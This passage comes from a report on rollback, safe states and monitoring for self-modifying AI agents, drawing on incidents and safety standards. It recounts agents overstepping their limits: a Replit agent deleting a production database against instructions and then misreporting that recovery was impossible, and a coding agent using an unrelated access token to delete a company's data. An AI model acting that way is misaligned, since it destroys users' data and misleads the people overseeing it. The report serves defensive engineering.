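- A compensatable action must come with its own recovery step. An agent that diverts traffic away from a server, for instance, has to supply the step that sends it back.
- An irreversible action does not run unless a human operator authorises it separately.

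The same types could apply to an agent's changes to its own configuration. Raising a timeout would be reversible if someone saved the old value, and deleting the only copy of a prompt would be irreversible. A gate can easily enforce a rule based on these types because it only has to look up the type. However, the type describes how to recover from an action, not whether the action is safe. Removing every spending limit is a reversible edit, but a lot of money could be gone before anyone reverses it.

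*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments rather than working systems. A survey by Ding and colleagues found no measured recovery rates and no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent. Database engineers already have suitable measures, such as how much recent work a recovery loses and how long it takes, but research on agent memory has not adopted them.

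### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

Krentsel and colleagues designed Exo to prevent shared failures, in which a faulty edit also disables the means of repair. They divide the harness into a part the agent may rewrite and a part it may not.

The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory handling, model calls and procedure for deciding when to improve itself. The protected part stores credentials, controls access to the sandbox in which the agent works, and keeps earlier versions of saved data. It also keeps a history of messages, tool calls and replacements that the agent can add to but cannot change or delete, so a faulty edit cannot erase the record of what went wrong. A new version takes effect only if the guardian, an independent gate in the protected part, activates it.

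Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected part, has about 20,000 lines of code, while the editable program that the agent starts with has about 1,000. An operator therefore has to trust a large body of code. Krentsel and colleagues prove that the protection holds in a simple model of the system if the agent cannot reach the protected storage or the guardian. They warn that Exo's development configuration does not meet this condition because it leaves files broadly writable.

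The paper also shows that if the first version of the agent has some property, and the guardian activates only versions with that property, every later version has it at activation. This guarantee depends on what the guardian checks. By default, it checks only that the new code builds, so a version that builds and then freezes would pass. According to the paper's appendix, recovering from a frozen version requires a separate authority that can stop it and start a fallback, which preserving the history does not provide. The paper suggests stricter guardians that would test a candidate in a copy of the environment or ask a person to approve it, but leaves them to future work.

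Exo can roll back the agent's program, its saved data and its sandbox separately. This lets an operator remove a bad edit without losing later work, but it can also leave the parts in states from different times, a problem Wu and colleagues found in Hermes and Cline. Because Exo's history records each rollback, an agent could in principle check whether an earlier test result still applies. The paper does not test whether agents do this.

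The appendix lists further limits. Restoring the program or the sandbox does not reverse external effects, which need recovery methods suited to each service. The contents of a sandbox snapshot depend on the provider. Snapshots of Docker images, a common way of packaging software, omit the memory of running programs and any source code that the sandbox reads from the host machine. They may therefore omit an agent's own code, which Exo makes available to the agent by connecting it to the sandbox from outside.

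The published experiments concern cost. In a long combat task in the online game RuneScape, Exo spent $3.71 on model calls, compared with $7.26 for OpenAI's Codex and $7.95 for another coding agent, Pi, with one run each. On AppWorld, letting Exo edit its own harness cut the cost of new tasks by 61%, with the same pass rate of 96.9%. Editing did not save money when the work had little repetition. On game quests that each required different steps, Exo cost $0.28 per point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. None of these experiments tested whether the agent could recover after being deliberately broken.

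### Old versions that no longer work

An old version may be unavailable when an operator needs it, even if the harness is well protected. Hermes keeps at most 20 saved copies per project by default, within a shared limit of 500 MB. If an agent edits files all day, Hermes could delete the last good copy before anyone notices a fault. LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit, so their saved copies last longer, but storage use grows until someone deletes old copies.

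Restoring a saved configuration can also fail to bring back the agent's old behaviour if something the configuration depends on is gone. For example, an operator might restore last month's prompt, which tells the agent to use a tool that someone has since deleted. The same happens if the configuration names a model that its provider has withdrawn. Keeping a version restorable therefore means keeping its dependencies too, and a gate could block deletion of any tool or skill that a saved version still needs.

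A rollback should not restore permissions that have since been withdrawn or money that has already been spent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats a restored agent as a new version that needs fresh authorisation.

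## Failures and records from working systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Incidents in working systems are less controlled, but they show what happened when someone urgently needed to undo a change. In most of the best-documented cases, a good copy of the old state existed, but the operators lost time or money because they did not know about it, could not get it to the broken machines, or restored only part of what had changed.

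### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted his production database, although he had told it not to touch anything, and then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credited the recovery to the service's saved checkpoints and said the agent had hallucinated its answer. Neither account mentions any test of the rollback before the incident.

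An agent's opinion about whether something can be undone is therefore poor evidence. Lemkin's agent was too pessimistic, and he could have lost the data if he had believed it. An agent that was too optimistic could lead a gate to approve an irreversible change. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering.

According to Replit's current *Data recovery* documentation, restoring a checkpoint returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to their earlier state, but does not change the production database. A separate recovery method can return production data to a chosen point in time.

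Vanlightly also describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It then tried to move each file into the missing folder, which destroyed the files. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder and could not recover them. The reversal failed because the agent's record of what it had done was wrong, and only a copy made beforehand would have helped.

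Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account of a data loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave full authority over the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. One request deleted the production database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

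The deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. According to Crane, Railway still could not tell him more than 30 hours later whether recovery was possible. Upsun, a competing provider, reports that Railway's chief executive stepped in on the Sunday evening to recover the data. Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, cites that account and says the recovered data came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site.

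Railway let users recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through its website, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately, according to Railway's explanation quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. A reviewer who had tested the undo only through the website would not have discovered that it didn't cover the agent's request.

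PocketOS recovered its data from backups it could not have counted on beforehand. In *URGENT*, a Railway support thread from around March 2026, support told a customer who had wiped a database that Railway kept no internal snapshots or disaster backups for such situations. After the PocketOS recovery, Railway's support bot told another customer, persone950, in *Database Recovery* that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. The databases and plans differed, so Railway may have been unable to help these customers, but the replies show that others cannot rely on getting the same recovery as PocketOS.

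### Changes to an agent's own configuration

In all three cases, the agent damaged a user's data but did not change its own configuration. Neither these accounts nor the studies described earlier document an agent in live use disabling itself by editing its own configuration. The lack of reports is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a developer who restarts a broken agent from a saved copy has little reason to publish an incident report, and few organisations have let agents rewrite their own control code for long.

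The closest case involves changes people made to an agent's harness. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) summarises a post-mortem that Anthropic published in April 2026 after weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. It had reduced the model's reasoning effort to gain speed, introduced a caching bug that discarded the model's thinking, and added an instruction to be less verbose, which made the model's code worse. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing.

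The agent kept working but performed worse, and three overlapping causes made it harder to tell which change to undo. Anthropic promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual releases. paddo points out that a staged release to 5% of users for six hours would not catch a fault that shows up only in complaints three weeks later.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

Failures of ordinary software are better documented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated one at Knight Capital, a trading firm, and published its findings in an October 2013 order. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that routed its customers' orders to the stock market. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. A technician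 failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August 2012, seven of Knight Capital's eight servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. Knight's staff looked for the cause while trading continued, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven working servers. This left the old code, in which the flag activated Power Peg, so those servers began to fail in the same way. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

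The rollback restored the earlier code on the seven servers. But the incoming orders, which were outside the recovery boundary, still carried the flag, and the old code interpreted it differently. A round-trip test that compared each server's files before the change and after the rollback would have passed. Knight would have had to send flagged orders to a restored server in a test environment to find the fault. An agent's rollback could fail in the same way if the agent reused an old tool's name for a new purpose, and other programs kept sending requests under that name after someone restored the old tool.

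Knight also missed a warning before the market opened. An internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this staging did little to test the code because the orders that exposed the fault did not arrive until 1 August.

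### Why CrowdStrike's correction came too late for crashed machines

The security company CrowdStrike makes sensor software that runs on customers' Windows machines and regularly receives small files specifying which behaviour to look for. The company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, found the problem quickly, and withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines.

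According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the new file made the sensor examine a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. CrowdStrike's checking program had missed the fault because it was also designed for 21 values.

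CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in just over an hour, which protected machines that had not yet received it. On many of the others, the sensor loaded while Windows was starting, read the file and crashed the machine again before it could download the correction. Some machines recovered after several restarts. For many others, someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which on encrypted disks also required a recovery key. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

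The CrowdStrike fault also blocked its own repair, because the machine needed a working system to fetch the fix. A small program that ran before the sensor and restored the previous file after a failed start would not have needed the network. For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent safeguard would be a saved configuration on the same machine and a program outside the harness that can load it. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once, and has since committed to releasing such files in stages.

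### Cloudflare and the difficulty of finding the cause

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, took much longer to identify its faulty change. On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, it changed the permissions on a database. According to the company's post-mortem, a query that used the database to produce a bot-detection configuration file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries. The software that handled web traffic crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network, so the fault spread almost at once.

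At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so some generated files were good and others bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Serious failures began at about 11:20, but the engineers did not stop the automatic distribution of new files until 14:24. They tested an older file, found that it worked and sent it to the whole network. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the remaining systems had recovered by 17:06.

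The engineers took about three hours to find the cause, then minutes to restore the old file. A proof that the file could be restored would not have shortened the search much. A log that linked each failure to the most recent configuration changes might have, although the change people had made was to database permissions and the crash came from a file that software had generated. The engineers also had to stop the generator before restoring the file, or it could have replaced the good version within five minutes. Similarly, if an agent keeps rewriting its own prompt, an operator has to pause the agent before restoring the old prompt.

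Automated recovery can fail by applying an old state at the wrong time. In an October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, as paddo describes it, two copies of a program were updating the records that direct traffic to a database service. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an outdated plan over a newer one. The other copy then cleaned up old plans and deleted the record that had just gone live. The database service was down for nearly three hours, and the effects on other services lasted about fourteen. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that routes web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours that month. It had a staged release and a known-good snapshot, but no test that covered two versions of its control system at once.

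### Rollbacks that nobody writes about

Post-mortems give a biased sample because companies usually write them about serious outages, and a rollback that works within seconds may leave no outage to explain. paddo gives a rare count from Stripe, a payments company, which released changes to its payment interfaces 5,978 times in one year. Its software automatically rolled back 1,100 of them (18%) because they failed checks, and the service stayed available more than 99.999% of the time. Stripe did not report how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. Even so, the figures suggest that rollback can be routine where a company has prepared for it.

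Accounts of agent failures can also leave out how the incident ended. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* retells the PocketOS deletion as a lesson about recovery without mentioning that Railway recovered the data. An executive at Commvault, which sells backup products, wrote the article. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of months of work, but the report is unconfirmed. Counting such stories cannot give a failure rate because nobody knows how many changes agents made without incident or how many mistakes their operators reversed without reporting them.

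### A company that doubled its changes

Records that cover every change at one company avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI tools within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each developer completed.

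At one company, the number of pull requests per active developer per month roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat, falling slightly, while people examined less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
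|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The revert rate may have stayed flat because the AI-written changes were about as sound as the earlier ones, or because people found a smaller share of the faults. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, but the study does not measure how many faults they caught. As noted earlier, Anthropic estimated that its own automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which is a reason not to assume that automated review caught what people missed.

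The number of reverts is also growing, even though the rate is flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen by 40% and all pull requests by 80%, which would reduce the share of reverts by about a fifth. The number matters more than the share to the people who have to carry out and check the reversals.

Developers may also have repaired faults by adding new changes instead of undoing old ones, and the revert rate does not include such repairs. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change. However, developers were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they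 were simply busier. The test is rough because it lacks data on which files each change touched.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. Its developers were changing products rather than an agent's harness. The study did not examine whether the reverts restored everything the original changes had affected.

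The decline in human attention extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Longer changes could explain some of the drop, because a reviewer may leave the same number of comments on more lines. Still, fewer comments leave less evidence that anyone understood a change well enough to know when to undo it.

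### The survey behind the 79% figure

Wu and colleagues open their study of rollback tools with the much-repeated figure that 79% of respondents to "a 2026 enterprise survey" had reversed an agent's action. Their reference list identifies the survey as *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026). Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building and governing agents, paid for the survey, and the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 408 technology leaders in the United States. The published report ends by describing how Kore.ai's product addresses the problems that the survey found.

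Kore.ai has published its 79% figure with two different meanings. In its press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), 79% is the share of respondents who have had to reverse an agent's action. In the main report, it is the share of consequential actions that needed manual reversal, which would be far more alarming. A company that reversed one of 10,000 such actions by its agents would count fully toward the first figure but hardly at all toward the second. The main report's notes describe its percentages as shares of respondents, so the press release's version is more plausible.

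Even on that reading, it is unclear which companies answered the question about reversals. According to the report, agents had taken consequential actions on their own at 82% of the companies. If Propeller Insights asked only those companies about reversals, the share of all respondents would be about 65%. A third Kore.ai page, *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), gives the share with consequential actions as 82% in one place and 79% in another.

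The press release and the report also differ on company size. The press release describes companies with at least 2,000 employees, while the report gives a range of 1,001 to 5,000. The press release gives a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points, but the margin for a simple random sample of 408 people would be about 4.9 points. A margin of 3.0 would require more than 1,000 people. The margin of error also doesn't account for the possibility that people with bad experiences were more willing to take part, or that they misremembered events.

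Kore.ai, the survey's sponsor, benefits from a high number. In October 2026, *Kore.ai Launches Autoloop, the Optimization Engine That Keeps AI Agents Performing* used the 79% to promote a product that keeps changing agents automatically after they go into use. The survey cannot show whether such a product would reduce reversals, because it covered agents' actions, not changes to their configurations. Kore.ai's interest does not make the answers false, and it is plausible that many companies have reversed at least one action.

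A high reversal rate can also be a sign of good monitoring. CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* describes a survey by another vendor, the communications company Sinch, in which 81% of companies that called their safeguards fully mature reported a rollback. Sinch's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that these companies notice failures that others miss. A "rollback" in this survey can mean taking an agent offline, which stops it without restoring an earlier state.

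Neither survey established how often recovery worked. To measure that, companies would have to record every change an agent made to its configuration, every attempt to undo one, and whether a check afterwards showed that the earlier state had been restored. They would also have to record how long each fault went unnoticed, since Cloudflare's engineers took hours to learn that they needed to restore a file, though restoring it took only minutes.

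## Safety rules that require a way back or a safe state

Few companies publish how often their rollbacks work, but some manufacturers must demonstrate a fallback before selling a product. The rules and standards for vehicles, industrial equipment and aircraft are mostly written for changes made by engineers, not by the system itself. None of those discussed here requires the fallback to be a return to the old version.

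### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. A manufacturer must ensure that, after a failed or interrupted update, a vehicle can either "restore systems to their previous version" or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk" when something has failed. A car that cannot reinstall its old software therefore still complies if it can reach a safe state.

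Summaries of the regulation tend to omit one of its two alternatives, restoring the previous version or reaching a safe state. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) lists only restoring the previous version. The software company itemis mentions only the safe state, writing that a failed update must lead to one. A rule for agents based on Zastrow's version would forbid changes that the car regulation allows.

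The clause applies only to wireless updates, not to those a workshop installs by cable, presumably because a technician is there to deal with a failure. A related clause allows a wireless update to start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. This requirement would transfer well to agents. Before a change takes effect, a gate could check that enough disk space, time and money remain to undo it, and that the recovery program's credentials will still be valid.

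An update can install correctly and then behave badly. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, arrived intact and crashed machines only when the sensor read it. It is unclear whether the regulation would treat such an update as failed, because it defines "execution" as installing and activating an update but does not define a failed update. One could argue that an update had failed if a control unit crashed at the moment of activation. The argument is much weaker if the update runs for a week before the brakes start to respond late.

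For such cases, the regulation relies mainly on checks before release. The manufacturer must have procedures for identifying which other systems interact with the updated one, and for checking whether the update suits the target vehicles' last known configuration and whether it affects anything needed for safe driving. It must also confirm that each update has passed verification and validation. Afterward, it must be able to give the authorities its records of software versions and target vehicles, for recalls and other purposes. The technical requirements do not oblige it to restore the old version when an installed update causes problems. They do require a description of the configuration before and after each update, but a description alone is not enough to reinstall the old version.

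Most faulty edits to an agent's prompt would fall into the same gap, because a prompt can load perfectly and still give bad instructions. Some update software closes part of the gap. According to *Update Rollback*, documentation from Foundries.io, a device that starts on a new system but cannot launch its applications goes back to the previous system and applications. An application that launches and then gives wrong answers would not trigger the rollback.

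The regulation also doesn't require a rollback test for every update. The approval authority or its technical service tests a sample vehicle of each type and assesses the manufacturer's update procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers show compliance through documents, presentations and audits. This approach is lighter than requiring an agent to prove reversibility before each change. It suits a manufacturer with stable procedures better than an agent that can rewrite its own.

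The regulation's definition of an update may cover configuration edits. The English text defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version "including a change of the configuration parameters". The Spanish text, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), is narrower and describes a new version that involves such a change. Only the original UN texts have legal force. A rule for agents should avoid this ambiguity by naming prompts, settings and stored rules.

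The UN's vehicle forum adopted another series of amendments in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises them as changes to the rules on software identification numbers.

### Industrial equipment and the meaning of a safe state

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The second edition (IEC, 2010) defines a safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved. Because the definition applies to the equipment rather than its control software, restoring a controller's old program doesn't put the equipment into a safe state if the valve is still open.

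According to a note to the definition, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, and some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. For example, cutting all power to the controller of a crane holding a load is safe only if a brake engages automatically.

Stopping a motor can take more than one step. Schneider Electric describes the Safe Stop 1 function, which slows the motor before removing its driving force. One version monitors the deceleration and removes the force once the speed is low enough. Another removes it after a fixed delay, which guarantees that the force is removed even if the motor has not slowed as planned, but the motor may still be turning at that point.

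The standard's definition of harm also needs adapting. RVS, a German research group, quotes it in a critical commentary as physical injury or damage to people's health, including through damage to property or the environment. An agent that deletes a customer's records might cause no harm in that sense. A rule for agents would have to list the harms that a safe state must prevent, such as lost data, unauthorised payments and leaked passwords.

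IEC 61508 has a procedure for modifying a system already in use. It starts with an authorised request, which must describe the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then analyse how the change would affect safety, and approval depends on the result. If the change affects safety, they return to the relevant stage of development and repeat the later stages, including the tests. The procedure focuses on showing that the modified system is safe, so a saved copy of the old one would not replace any of this work.

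For the upper three of its four safety levels, the standard's software part rates dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running, as "not recommended". It gives the same rating to fault correction by artificial intelligence. A developer who used either would have to justify the choice. An agent that rewrote its own control code during operation would go against the standard's advice at those levels, even if it could undo the change. It could still draft a modification for engineers to take through the full procedure without going against that advice.

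### How reliable a fallback has to be

The four levels are called safety integrity levels. According to The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, a higher level requires a lower chance of failure when the function is needed or, for functions in continuous use, a lower frequency of dangerous failures. The standard uses the chance of failure for functions needed no more than once a year. The last column below gives the number of consecutive trials without failure needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a function has reached the band.

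| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

An undo that only just meets EvoUndo's pass mark of 19 in 20 could fail about 15% of the time, which is too often even for level 1, the lowest level, although the pass mark itself appears to match that level. An undo that worked on all 40 hidden states would reach level 1 if those states were representative.

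The per-hour figures are harder to demonstrate by testing. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the upper limit for level 1, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one agent. Thirty-four agents could cover this in a year if they failed independently, but agents with the same model and harness tend to share faults.

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* notes that the limit applies to the entire safety-related system. For an undo, this includes saving the witness, storing it, detecting the fault, triggering the recovery and restoring the old state. If each step independently failed 3% of the time, the whole recovery would fail about 14% of the time. EvoUndo's tests did not cover detecting a fault during use, so its success rates don't measure the reliability of the whole recovery.

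Meeting the numerical failure target for a level is also not enough to claim that level. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor wears out, but a software fault appears every time its triggering conditions occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies largely on prescribed methods of design, review and testing, which get stricter at each level. An operator could use the bands to decide how many rollback tests to run, but passing 299 of them wouldn't be enough to call an agent's undo "level 2".

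### A simple controller that takes over

A safety function can also intervene while the main controller is still working. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed such a design, the Simplex architecture, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software without stopping the equipment. A complex controller normally runs the equipment, and a much simpler one stands by. Engineers verify the simple controller thoroughly but don't have to prove that the complex one is correct.

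Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and the fallback was a secondary controller that used well-understood control laws from the older Boeing 747, rather than a previous version of the new controller.

The switch works as follows:

1. Before operation, engineers work out the set R of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits.
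2. During operation, a monitor repeatedly measures the current state x.
3. The monitor calculates every state the system could reach before the simple controller could take effect.
4. If all of those states are in R, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the switch hands control to the simple one.
5. The simple controller brings the system well inside the limits. Depending on the design, the complex controller may then resume or stay off until someone has examined it.

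If δ is the longest delay between a measurement and the simple controller taking effect, the condition for leaving the complex controller in charge is

Reach(x, δ) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, δ) contains every state the system could enter within that time.

Suppose a car travels toward a wall at 20 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to switch controllers. It covers 10 metres during the delay if its speed stays constant, and another 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. The monitor has to act before the distance to the wall falls below 60 metres, or earlier if the complex controller could accelerate during the delay. At 40 metres, the car can no longer stop in time even though it has not hit anything, so a monitor that waits for a violation acts too late.

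The standards body ASTM International made this approach a standard practice for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to aircraft more generally in 2021. The practice, whose current title uses the term "run-time assurance", describes a monitor and a switch that hand control from a complex function to a recovery function. Developers can offer this method to a regulator, but the practice does not legally require every aircraft to have such a fallback.

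Simplex covers part of what the car regulation does not. If an update installs correctly and then drives the system toward a limit, the simple controller takes over without anyone having to find the faulty change or restore the old software. Three conditions must hold for this to work with an agent.

The boundary must be measurable. Spending, deleted files and requests per minute are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure for misleading advice or for a summary that omits the important fact. Banerjee and colleagues' wrapper, which replaces a model's failed answer with a proven fallback, has the same structure as Simplex and also protects only conditions that a program can check.

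The monitor needs time to act. If an agent may spend at most $1,000 and could make ten payments of up to $20 each before the monitor can cut it off, the monitor has to step in at $800. If the bank reports payments an hour late, the margin must cover everything the agent could spend in that hour. For an action that crosses the boundary in one step, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the monitor has to inspect the request before it runs, because watching the state would reveal the problem too late.

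The agent must also be unable to alter the fallback, the monitor or the limits. Keeping their code in a protected folder is not enough, because a faulty agent could still use up the memory the monitor needs. The monitor could also rely on a log that the agent writes. If that log leaves out a payment, the monitor will calculate the wrong total, however well engineers have verified the monitor's code, so it should get the total from the bank instead.

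An agent's fallback is usually much less capable than a second flight controller. A simple program can refuse new payments, but it can't take over a negotiation with a supplier. For many agents, the recovery function could only stop safely and call a person.

### When a security rule forbids the rollback

Safety engineers want to be able to return to the last version that worked, but security engineers sometimes need to prevent that. Suppose version 5 of an agent's configuration fixes a vulnerability that lets a malicious web page make the agent reveal passwords, but also breaks invoicing. Returning to version 4 would restore invoicing but bring back the vulnerability.

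*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018, calls for a way to restore damaged firmware (the low-level software built into devices) to a trustworthy state. It also recommends that devices be able to prevent unauthorised updates to an earlier genuine version with a security weakness. Checking for a valid signature does not prevent such updates, because the earlier version also came from the manufacturer.

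*Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues based on their experience at Google, rejects both allowing every rollback and forbidding them all. Allowing every rollback can bring back a known vulnerability, and attackers are more likely to have a reliable exploit for an old one. Forbidding rollbacks leaves operators with a faulty new version until someone builds a newer one. The chapter instead proposes lists of banned versions, minimum security version numbers, and new signing keys that replace those used for old releases.

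A minimum security version number can allow rollback to a vulnerable version at first and block it later. Each release carries a security number, which rises only when developers fix a vulnerability, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. Suppose version 4 has security number 1 and version 5 has number 2. When the operator installs version 5, the stored minimum stays at 1, so the device can still return to version 4. Once version 5 has proved stable, the operator raises the minimum to 2. The device will then reject version 4, but it can still return to version 5 if a later version is faulty.

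This leaves a period in which an attacker who could trigger a rollback might reopen the hole. The operator has to weigh that risk against the risk that version 5 is faulty. If attackers are already exploiting the hole, it may be better to raise the minimum at once and rely on a safe state if version 5 fails. The UN vehicle regulation allows this, since a manufacturer may provide a safe state instead of restoring the old version, but a rule for agents that required restoration in every case would not.

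The agent must not control the stored minimum. Joyner and colleagues describe a similar counter, called an epoch, and warn that an attacker with brief control of a system could do lasting damage by advancing it very quickly. They suggest a fixed limit on how fast it can rise. An agent could cause the same damage by accident if it raised its minimum above every version that works, because the gate would block the old copies from loading even though they still existed.

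Joyner and colleagues find components that install their own updates especially difficult, because a maliciously modified component may block its own replacement. A self-modifying agent has the same weakness, which is another reason to have a separate program perform the rollback.

Their chapter also warns that a recovery can fail because a certificate that was valid when someone saved the old version has since expired. An operator in a hurry may then be tempted to switch off certificate checks, which the chapter considers worse than using certificates with no expiry date. It recommends one system for both routine releases and emergency rollbacks, so that operators use it regularly.

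The conflict is often avoidable in an agent's configuration. If the security fix and the invoicing change are separate, independent entries, an operator can undo one, keep the other and test the result.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

The obvious safe state for a power press is standing still, because then nobody can get hurt. An agent's safe state is less obvious because it depends on what the agent has already done and who is waiting for it.

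Sometimes stopping the agent is enough. Suppose an agent is writing a market report in an isolated folder when a monitor detects that a new prompt makes it invent sources. Nobody has received the report, no other system is waiting for a reply, and the agent holds nothing that others need. Ending the process at any moment would cause only delay and lost work, so a program that can reliably do this and withdraw the agent's credentials is an adequate fallback.

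An agent that stops partway through a change does no further harm itself, but it may leave a shared system in an unsafe state, between two working configurations. Suppose it is replacing the password that eight servers use to reach a database. It changes the password on the database and then updates the servers one at a time. If it stops after three, the other five can't reach the database, and any service that needs all eight fails.

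Engineers can redesign this task so that the agent can stop partway safely. The database first accepts both passwords. The agent then updates the eight servers, checks that each one connects, and disables the old password only after all eight pass. If it stops before the last step, all eight servers still work. The old password stays valid for longer than planned, so someone has to finish the job, but it isn't an emergency unless the password has leaked. This applies the idea of intermediate safe states from IEC 61508, since each step leaves the system in an acceptable condition.

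Some tasks need continuous control. An agent that assigns ambulances to emergency calls has no safe time to stop, because new calls keep arriving. Its safe state has to include a replacement, such as a simple rule that sends the nearest free ambulance, or dispatchers who can take over. The replacement needs an up-to-date list of calls and vehicles from a source other than the faulty agent. Dispatchers also have to be on duty and have recent practice assigning ambulances themselves.

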